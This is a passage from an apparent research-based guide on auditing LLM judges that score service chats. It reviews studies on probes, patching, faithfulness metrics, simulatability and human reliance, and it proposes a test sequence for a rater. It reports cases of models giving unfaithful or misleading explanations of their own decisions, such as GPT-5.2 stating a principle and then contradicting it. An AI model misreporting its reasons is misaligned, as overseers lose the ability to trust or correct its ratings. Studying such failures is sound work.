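Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 evaluators and 14 datasets. In their main comparison, 50 judges chose the better of two answers on eight benchmarks, and the researchers used a probe to predict the human choice from the same judges' activations. The table gives the average agreement with the human labels on five of the benchmarks and across all eight. They also combined each judge's results for both orders of the answers to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The last column is for a classifier given only the lengths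 of the answers.

| Benchmark | Verdict | Both orders combined | Probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% | 80% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% | 96% |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 62% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 52% |
| HH-RLHF | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% | 49% |
| Mean of all eight | 57.7% | 62.5% | 72.1% | 66% |

On adversarial LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one, the judges did worse than guessing, while the probe was right 84.6% of the time. Some of the probe's accuracy comes from length, because the shorter answer is usually the better one on this benchmark and a probe can learn this from the labels. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The judges'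 activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect.

The advantage mostly disappears on benchmarks where length doesn't predict the human choice. On HH-RLHF, combining the two orders, which requires no labels, worked better than the probe.

The most relevant test for conversation ratings used two datasets in Indian languages, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The probe had no advantage. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge given only one answer can't favour the longer or the first. But the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.006 and 0.013), and each dataset had only 80 scores, so it is hard to tell whether the activations contained nothing useful or the task was unsuitable for the test. Either way, the large gains on pairs of answers are not evidence that a probe would improve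 a single score like the refund chat's 6.

### Where the verdict forms

The same study used patching to find how far into the network a judge's verdict forms. The researchers ran a judge on two answers, then again with their order reversed. At one layer, they copied the activation from the second run into the first, at the token where the judge gives its verdict, and let the first run finish.

Patching first flipped the verdict reliably at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. The researchers also read the verdict directly, by applying the judge's own final output step to the activations of earlier layers. This first gave the final verdict at a median of 91% of the way through. In a model with 32 layers, these depths would be around layers 19 and 29. Patching worked at an earlier layer than direct reading in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

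In between, the activations can determine the verdict in a form that later layers can use but this method can't read. An auditor who couldn't read the verdict halfway through the layers could wrongly conclude that the verdict wasn't yet determined. The depths are approximate because only ten were tested, with 8 to 12 pairs of answers per judge. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, at 90 to 100% of the depth.

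In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) investigated why judges can give inconsistent results when the answer format changes. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Researchers traced which connections between components affected a 1–5 rating and which affected a yes-or-no answer, in five models on five tasks. The two kinds of answer shared components in the middle and later layers, then used separate ones near the output. If the refund chat got a 6 on one scale and a fail on another, the judge might have assessed it the same way both times and only converted that assessment into an answer differently.

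The shared components aren't equally specialised in every model. Disabling them in Qwen2.5-7B reduced its accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%, while disabling an equal number of randomly chosen components reduced it to about 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, disabling the shared components left accuracy at 18%, compared with about 56% for random ones, so the components involved in judging seem to be needed for factual knowledge too. The tasks covered grammar, logical inference, sentence similarity, preferences between answers and review sentiment, but not rating whole conversations.

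### Information a judge has but may not use

Suppose a probe can predict from a judge's activations, with 99% accuracy, whether a chat's header contains the word "trainee". This isn't surprising, because the header is part of the judge's input. It also doesn't show that the word affected the score, since the judge might have given the refund chat the same 6 if the agent had been senior.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

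- The information can be decoded from the activations.
- Changing the activations changes the verdict.
- The judge used that information to reach its verdict.

They provide evidence for the first two and say they haven't established the third. The first doesn't imply the third, because a probe can pick up a pattern that later layers don't use. A probe also performs some computation of its own. For example, the activations might represent M4's coldness and the customer's two earlier contacts separately, and a probe trained on customer satisfaction could learn to combine them even if the judge never did.

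The first two claims don't imply the third, even together. Patching replaced the whole activation at a layer, so it showed that something in that activation could change the verdict, but not that the information the probe found was responsible.

A more specific test is to remove one pattern from the activations. The researchers found the direction in each judge's activations that corresponded to longer answers and subtracted it. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, so the direction did affect the judges' output. But agreement with the human labels didn't improve. The judges stopped favouring longer answers but didn't start using the information about quality that the probe could find.

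### What an auditor could use now

When the probe has low confidence, an auditor could treat the verdict as doubtful and review the case. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked cases by confidence and averaged the accuracy over different cut-offs, from keeping only the most confident cases to keeping them all. On LLMBar, this average was 0.82 with the probe and 0.43 with the judge's own verdicts and confidence. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, though, the probe did slightly worse than the judge.

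A contact centre would need labels from its own conversations, because a probe trained on other benchmarks beat the judge's verdict on only one of the eight benchmarks. One of the comparisons used 256 human labels, and a centre could feasibly check that many calls. Since the probe didn't help with rubric scores, the centre should also test it on calls held out from training.

The other use is to check a stated reason. The judge's stated reason for giving the refund chat a 6 was a lack of empathy, but it may have given that score because it interpreted M4 as a refusal to pay. To test this, someone could collect pairs of replies that differ only in warmth, find the direction in the judge's activations that separates them, and remove it while the judge scores the chat. They could then repeat the test with pairs that differ only in whether the reply is a refusal. If removing the warmth direction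 left the score at 6 and removing the refusal direction raised it, the auditor would have grounds to doubt the stated reason.

Directions need the same caution as feature names. Nadaf found directions for six concepts and added each one to Skywork's activations. Adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, but adding "hedging", nearly its opposite, raised it by 0.71. All six directions raised the score, so they may share something that isn't reflected in their names. An auditor should therefore also test a direction that ought to have no effect. Editing M4 and scoring the chat again is much simpler, and removing directions is worth the effort only when an edit can't distinguish between the possible reasons for the score.

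These checks test reasons that someone has already thought of. None of the methods produces a readable account of how the judge arrived at a score of 6 from the six messages.

Many auditors can't use these tests because commercial raters are often available only through an interface that returns text and perhaps some probabilities. Nadaf acknowledges that the library can't analyse such models. A company could run the same tests on an openly available model, but the results would explain that model's score for the refund chat, not the score the agent received. The tests would apply if the company already used the open model as its rater, though they can be slow. On one high-end graphics processor, Nadaf's software needed about 10 seconds to divide the scores of a pair of answers among Skywork's components, and about 30 minutes to patch all 64.

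## How can an explanation be tested?

Many auditors can rerun a rater on an altered conversation, even though few can look inside it, and this is enough to test much of what an explanation implies. A highlight on M4 implies that M4 affected the score. A remark about a lack of empathy implies that the rater should penalise coldness in other conversations too. Advice to apologise implies that an apology would have earned a higher score. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so a vendor's claim to have validated its explanations means little unless the vendor says which test it used.

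### Did the cited passages matter?

Researchers usually test highlighted passages with two numbers. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when they remove those passages, and sufficiency is how much it falls when they keep only them.

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Here f is the rater's score, x is the conversation and R is the set of cited passages. Good citations should have high comprehensiveness, because the score depends on them, and sufficiency near zero, because they can produce the score by themselves. In the refund chat, only the agent's messages are removed, so "M6 alone" means that the agent's other two messages are gone but the customer's messages remain.

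| Cited | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| M4 | 8 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| M4 and M6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The figures for M6 are close to ideal. Removing the refund lowers the score by four points, and keeping only the refund gives a score within one point of the real one. The minus sign means that M6 alone scores too high, because it leaves out the cold reply.

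An auditor has to decide whether a citation implies credit or blame before calculating anything. M4 is a very poor citation by the usual standard, but if the judge cites it as a fault, removing it should raise the score, so we would expect the −2 if the complaint is true. The sufficiency of 5 shows that M4 can't account for a 6 by itself, but a complaint doesn't imply that it could. For a complaint, it is more useful to compare the score with M4 alone (1) to the score without any of the agent's messages (2).

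Some versions of these formulas hide the difference. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compares methods for extracting the passages behind a classifier's predictions of whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Its formulas replace negative differences with zero and rescale the results against a fully masked text, so that higher is better on both measures. With the refund chat's scores divided by ten, these formulas give M6 a perfect 1 on both. M4 gets 0 for comprehensiveness, the same as a message with no effect. That may be acceptable for finding what supported a label, but a coach would miss the most useful message in the chat.

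#### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

For a single message, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out number. A tool that highlights the message with the highest leave-one-out number therefore also gets the highest comprehensiveness possible for one message, so a good result confirms only that the tool subtracted correctly.

Two of the methods Namazov and colleagues compared have a similar advantage. MaRC searches directly for short passages that score well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. ISR collects candidates from several attribution methods and picks the one whose removal changes the prediction most. The table gives the rescaled measures.

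| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Random passages | 0.25 | 0.45 |

MaRC ranks first on both of the measures it targets. ISR ranks second on comprehensiveness, which is close to the rule it uses to select passages, but hardly beats random passages on sufficiency. Another test, ROAR, removes the highlighted words and retrains the classifier to see how much its accuracy falls. Attention weights did best on ROAR, although they looked no better than chance on the other two tests.

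Namazov and colleagues suggest that MaRC and ISR rely on whole spans of text, whereas ROAR gives better scores to methods that find important single words. But the results are also consistent with the deletion measures favouring methods that optimise them. The amount of text highlighted may matter too, because a method that highlights more removes more text in one test and keeps more in the other. Across ten cases, MaRC selected 5,183 tokens and a legal expert selected 3,959.

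Most auditors can't use ROAR because it requires retraining, and the results would describe the retrained model rather than the deployed one. But they can compare the cited passages with random passages of the same length. Random passages scored 0.45 for comprehensiveness in this study, so a vendor's score of 0.45 would be no better than random selection. Auditors can also test a passage with a different kind of change from the one the attribution method used. If leave-one-out picked M4, rewriting M4 is a more independent test than deleting it again.

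### Does the explanation help anyone predict the rater?

A good explanation should also help the reader predict ratings they haven't seen. Simulatability tests measure this by having someone read a conversation and its rating, then predict the rating of an altered version, with and without the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the improvement with normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

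NSG = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

A(with) and A(without) are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%, which means the explanation eliminated a third of the errors. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction with the explanation, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanation lowered accuracy.

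This version counts each prediction as right or wrong, which suits yes-or-no verdicts. For scores from 1 to 10, a company could replace the share of wrong predictions with the average distance from the judge's score, since guessing 7 when the judge gives 8 is better than guessing 3.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answers. The researchers paired each record with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, making 7,000 pairs. Five language models then predicted each model's answer for the second record.

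Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes records but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations had no clear benefit or did harm. Empathy is more a matter of judgment than a diabetes diagnosis, so the diabetes figure may be a poor guide to service ratings.

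#### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues also measured how often an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the ten models with published figures, this ranged from 5.8% of cases (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B).

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men, even though its stated principle called for continuing straight.

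When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often if the two records differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. The misleading explanations therefore don't seem to come mainly from hiding a social bias. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have trouble explaining how they use the features most relevant to the task.

A model that gives different answers to the same question also limits the possible gain. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most common answer would achieve an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. A low NSG for an inconsistent judge is therefore partly due to the inconsistency, though most of the shortfall here had another cause.

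#### Which changes should the test include?

The result depends on which alterations the tester chooses. If they all give M4 a warmer tone, a reader who knows that the judge complained about empathy will expect higher scores and will usually be right. If they all change the header from "trainee" to "senior", the justification gives the reader no reason to expect the score to rise from 6 to 7. A vendor could therefore report a high gain or none for the same justification.

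Mayne and colleagues used real records because artificial changes can produce implausible cases. However, real records can make it harder to find what causes a rating. If cold replies in real chats are usually short, a reader who believes that the judge marks replies down for coldness will predict its ratings well even if it actually marks them down for being short. A long, cold reply would expose the mistake, but such replies may be rare in real data, so someone may have to write one.

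#### Do people predict better?

The predictors in that experiment were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may have come from considering the same question a second time. Still, an auditor who feels much surer after reading a justification may not understand the judge much better.

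Explanations helped language models far more in the same study. They raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over explanations from three models. The predicting models could apparently decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. But the difference is large enough that a high NSG with language models as predictors doesn't show that the explanations help people.

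The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Sometimes a convincing detail led participants away from a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. For the refund chat, "showed little empathy" is a usable criterion if the next chat contains another dismissive reply, but it helps much less if the next agent is polite but slow.

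#### Highlights compared with written reasons

The same researchers later compared several kinds of explanation on one task in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The test covered 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the range of gains across the three models.

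| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence, with its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Influential text rewritten as a fluent sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The attributions came from deleting parts of the passage, and fixed templates turned most of them into text. A plain statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence was much more useful than a smoother rewrite. If this holds for ratings, a screen should highlight whole messages or sentences instead of scattered words, and a vendor shouldn't have a language model polish the explanation without testing what is lost.

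Justifications written after the answer, the kind auditors often see, helped only slightly. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but it may not have faithfully described what the model did.

### Can an explanation predict well without being faithful?

An explanation may help a reader predict a model simply because it contains useful information about the task. One question in the Wikipedia experiment was about the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which led GPT-5-mini to predict correctly that the model would decline to give a date. Any careful reader could have found that fact in the passage, and it would have helped predict any competent model's answer.

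Hong and Roth measured how much of the benefit is general by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. They conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task.

Mayne and colleagues anticipated the objection that any plausible explanation would work equally well, and ran a similar check. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If the objection were right, the swap should make no difference.

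| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The Gemma models don't produce separate reasoning that they could reread before explaining an answer, so rereading can't account for their advantage.

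The reply shows that self-explanations contain only a little information specific to the model, since about nine-tenths of the NSG remained after the swap. Some of that remainder may still come from faithful explanations, because two models that give the same answer may have reached it in similar ways. The experiment can't separate the effect of shared methods from that of general knowledge.

An explanation based only on general knowledge can often predict a classifier's outputs on familiar data. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain classifiers that predicted diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, without giving it any tools to examine them. Predictions derived from its explanations matched the classifiers' outputs 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that did query the classifiers scored 70%. In a computer game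 whose characters had been trained to have unusual goals, explanations written without tools scored only 14%.

The diabetes data came from the same source that gave Mayne and colleagues their highest NSG. Their formula corrects for what the predictor could do without an explanation, but not for the general medical knowledge that an explanation adds. Anyone testing a deployed judge should therefore also try swapping in another judge's justifications. If another judge's justification for a 6 helps people just as much, the deployed judge's justification may be giving them general information about customer service.

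### Does acting on the explanation work?

A true reason can still be useless to someone who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from the rules for US public housing. A family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a denial. A language model's explanation mentions only the assets, so the family reduces them, applies again, and is denied again because of the home.

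The study used seven rule systems, covering software permissions and US benefits, written so that a program could compute the decision for any request. Twenty language models explained the denials. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision without changing what the person had asked for.

When several reasons apply, a single reason passes only if it shares a fact with all the others, because changing that fact can then remove them all. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons had no single reason that was enough, so an explanation usually had to mention more than one.

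The share of explanations that passed on these denials ranged from 23% to 99%, depending on the model. The five frontier models each scored at least 92% overall, but averaged 84% on denials with four or more reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

The test is lenient because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites reverses the decision, even if the explanation doesn't identify that change. Arunkumar V therefore had three small models tell people what to change, and applied the advice exactly as written. The advice reversed the decision in only 17 to 21% of cases, while 25 to 34% of the same explanations passed the lenient test.

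#### The wrong question for a judge

Three LLM judges also rated the correctness of the reasons from 1 to 5, and gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These high ratings are understandable because most of the reasons were true. For example, the family's assets did exceed the limit. But the judges weren't asked about the reasons an explanation leaves out, and whether acting on it works depends on those.

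The ratings were therefore almost no help in finding explanations that worked. Given one that worked and one that didn't, the judges ranked the working one higher about 56 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the judges were asked instead whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, the figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B. It was only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B, so accuracy also depends on how capable the judge is.

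These judges could read the rules and work out the consequences. An auditor has no such rules for an LLM judge that gives free overall scores, so they need to make the change and run the judge again. But the problem of having several reasons for one result still applies to conversations. Under the pass rule that Laskar and colleagues used, a chat with poor workflow adherence and an invented action fails on both grounds. A coach who mentions only the workflow gives a true reason, but the chat would still fail if the workflow were fixed.

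A true explanation can also leave out a change needed to reach a threshold. Suppose the agent in the refund chat needs a 9 for a bonus. In the earlier invented results, adding an apology to M4 raised the score only to 8, and the agent also needed to promise to check the payment. "Showed little empathy" would then be true, but an agent who responded only by adding the apology would still miss the bonus.

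### What does a reader's approval measure?

Asking people whether explanations are good is much easier than running any of these tests. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested LLM judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on short texts, such as whether an answer was harmful. They inspected a subset of the written explanations from three judges and classed up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ as high quality, compared with 80% to 86% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

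The two better judges' few inadequate explanations were based on a different interpretation of the task from the human annotator's. Explanations also tended to be better when the verdict was correct. Both findings suggest that the rating measured whether an explanation made a good case for the right verdict. Biskupski and Kleber didn't alter the texts to test whether the verdicts depended on the stated reasons, so the 98% isn't evidence of faithfulness.

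Readers would probably also have approved of many justifications in the planted-cue experiments, even though a label had changed the verdicts. Similarly, the explanations of the computer game produced without tools scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them were right.

#### When experts reject an explanation

An expert's disapproval of an explanation is no better a test of its faithfulness than approval. Namazov and colleagues had a legal expert read the passages that MaRC and ISR had extracted from ten human rights cases. The expert judged whether each set of passages supported finding a violation, and whether it was enough to infer one. Seven of MaRC's ten sets and nine of ISR's failed on both counts. Many of the passages were fragments, such as dates or nouns without a verb. A second expert, by contrast, had selected whole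 paragraphs or long stretches of them.

The expert rejected MaRC's passages, although they had the best deletion scores in the study. The classifier may have relied on fragments that mean nothing to a lawyer, in which case the explanations were faithful and showed that nobody should use the classifier to decide cases. Or MaRC may have found fragments that change the classifier's output when isolated but don't reveal how it handles a normal case. Nobody can tell which is true just by reading the passages.

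If a company uses auditors' feedback to drop the kinds of explanation they dislike, it may drop the ones that expose a bad rater.

Only one expert judged the final passages, and ten cases is a small sample. Three LLM judges were poor substitutes for the expert. Their agreement with the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), depending on the model, the question and the prompt.

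A strong LLM's opinion is sometimes useful. When Arunkumar V asked GPT-6 Luna only for the overall quality of an explanation, it ranked a working explanation above a failing one about 89% of the time. But it was given the rules and the application. Someone who reads the refund chat and the judge's justification has no comparable information to show what lowered the score.

### A test sequence for a deployed rater

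FAX, a method proposed by Kim and colleagues, shows one way to test a written explanation. A language model divides the explanation into claims and works out what each one predicts. It then runs the system being explained on an altered input where the prediction could fail. If the prediction fails, the claim is refuted, and the final explanation omits or corrects it. If the prediction holds, the claim is corroborated. If the result is unclear, the claim remains inconclusive.

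In the computer game, 46% of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were right, compared with 17% when the same system skipped this checking and 18% when the language model only reflected on its draft. FAX has some of the same built-in advantage as MaRC, because the researchers also scored it by running the system on altered inputs. This is less of a concern here because an auditor wants explanations that stay correct when the inputs are altered. The comparison also didn't include a version that could make as many extra runs without choosing them to test particular claims.

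An auditor can follow the same pattern by hand. For the refund chat, the sequence might be:

| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Score the unchanged chat ten times | The 6 was a fluke of one run |
| 2. Search the transcript for each quotation | The judge invented or misquoted the evidence |
| 3. Remove M4 and, separately, M2 | M4 made no difference, or removing any message would have the same effect |
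| 4. Make M4 warm but equally short, then long but still cold | M4 lowered the score only because it was short |
| 5. Change "trainee" to "senior" and, separately, remove the earlier contacts from M3 | One of these details had a large effect that the judge didn't mention |
| 6. Make the recommended change exactly as written | The advice doesn't raise the score, or doesn't raise it enough |
| 7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 on a random sample of chats | The explanation of the refund chat passed by luck |
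| 8. Have people predict scores with no explanation, with this judge's and with another judge's | The explanations don't help people, or help only by adding general knowledge |

The auditor should write down the predictions before running anything, because otherwise almost any result can seem to fit the justification. If the justification is "showed little empathy", the auditor would predict that the short, warm reply will raise the score and the long, cold one won't.

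Steps 3 to 6 use seven altered chats. Running each of them and the original ten times takes 80 runs, which is practical for a disputed rating but not for every rating. As with the earlier edits, ten runs may be too few to detect a half-point penalty for trainees in step 5. In that case, the auditor should record the header's effect as inconclusive and run more tests if the agent's pay depends on it.

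An explanation can still be right when a prediction based on it fails. If removing M4 had changed nothing, another message might have duplicated its effect, so the auditor should try removing both. If a warm reply had not raised the score, what the auditor considers warm might differ from what the judge scores as warm, so the auditor should try two or three wordings before rejecting the claim.

Step 8 is the most expensive because it needs people and many chats, but a company could do it once before introducing a new kind of explanation. The results apply only to the model and prompt tested. When the vendor changes either, the company has to repeat the sequence on at least a sample of chats.

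## Do explanations help auditors catch wrong ratings?

Suppose the judge faithfully reports that it gave credit for one proof of identity when it rated the agent in the refund chat. Only an auditor who remembers that the company requires two will see that the score is too high. To find out whether explanations help, someone has to give them to auditors and count their mistakes.

Experiments on people who work with AI advice measure at least five outcomes:

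- accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right
- acceptance of correct ratings
- correction of wrong ratings
- time per decision
- trust in the rater, or confidence in the decision

An explanation can improve some of these and worsen others. In this invented example, auditors review 100 yes-or-no verdicts, of which 80 are right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
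| Correct verdicts accepted (of 80) | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected (of 20) | 12 | 7 |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 72 | 81 |

With explanations, the auditors make 9 more correct decisions than without them, but they accept 13 wrong verdicts instead of 8. Even with explanations, they make only one more correct decision than they would by accepting every verdict.

The overall figure depends on how often the rater is right:

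accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of verdicts that are right, a is the share of right verdicts that auditors accept, and c is the share of wrong verdicts that they correct. The explanations raised a from 0.75 to 0.925 but lowered c from 0.6 to 0.35, so they improve accuracy only if p is above about 0.59. A company may send auditors mainly the verdicts that an employee has appealed or that the rater gave with low confidence, and p is probably lower for those.

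*HoT* (2025) uses the same formula to estimate the benefit of highlighting the facts in a language model's answer that come from the question. The paper combines people's measured accuracy on right and wrong answers with the accuracy of five models on 17 datasets, and estimates that highlights would make users 3.33 percentage points more accurate on average. It links this gain to the models' high accuracy, which is at least 80% on most of the datasets. High model accuracy would explain the gain only if highlights helped people more with right answers than with wrong ones, so the average gain is weak evidence of whether highlights help people catch errors.

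### People reviewing transcripts

A search found no experiments in which people audit automated scores of whole conversations, though some may exist. The closest study it found is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which 416 people answered 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions were about conversations or records of AI agents, such as which of two replies a user had preferred, whether a model was lying, or whether an agent's plan was unsafe.

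Some participants worked without help. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked through subtasks that Gemini had split the question into, with suggested answers wherever Gemini was confident. The researchers took the most common answer from three people as the human answer to each question. The table compares people who had no help with people who had each kind of help.

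| | Three candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

As in the invented example, the subtasks raised overall accuracy but led to far fewer corrections. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. For someone looking for dangerous behavior in test logs, the loss on unsafe plans outweighs the gain on safe ones.

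Letting people choose from a list of the model's candidate answers rarely helped them avoid its mistakes. When the top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about lying and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't simply following it. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have been more persuasive.

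The evidence has two weaknesses. The records don't show that participants were assigned to the conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Shi and colleagues also judged whether the model was wrong by its separate benchmark answer, which could differ from the advice a participant saw. Still, both kinds of help produced large falls, of 16 and 14 points.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found that dividing a task into parts failed completely for detecting deception. Shi and colleagues explain that the parts highlighted what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A score for each rubric criterion could distract an auditor in the same way if every criterion looks fine on its own and the problem is in how the messages fit together.

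### Evidence without a verdict

A Google DeepMind study shows that the type of explanation matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and given a verdict with a confidence level. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of this output. Each group had about 72 people.

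The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly below unaided |
| The same, plus confidence | 84% | significantly below unaided |

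Search results and quotations were the only help that significantly improved accuracy overall. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Showing an overall verdict alone caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy, but showing a verdict with a confidence level did.

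The equivalent for an LLM judge would be to show the auditor the messages it cites and leave out the score and justification. This may help less, because the web quotations gave people information they would otherwise have had to find themselves, whereas an auditor of the refund chat can already see all six messages. Citations could save more effort in a 10,000-word test log, where finding the relevant passage is a large part of the work. But they could also mislead the auditor if the judge cites only messages that support its score.

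The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate without help on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people significantly less accurate. Part of the improvement could have come from better raters staying in the pool. Even so, a company that tests a display on new auditors should test it again once they have experience.

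Jain and colleagues also tried accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and using a majority vote of human raters otherwise. This raised accuracy on all the sentences from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters saw search results and quotations. The method works only if the AI's confidence is lower where it is likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help on their broader set of tasks. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the human or AI answers alone, whichever were better.

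### Can the reader check the reasons?

Explanations that readers can check are more likely to expose errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though they increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did.

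Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when the explanation was consistent or absent. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained inconsistencies, so the result may depend on those particular questions. An inconsistency also helps only if the reader notices it, and a fluent justification for a wrong answer may not contain any.

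The most encouraging result comes from a study that used logic questions from law school admissions tests. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 people to four groups and gave each person ten questions. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly.

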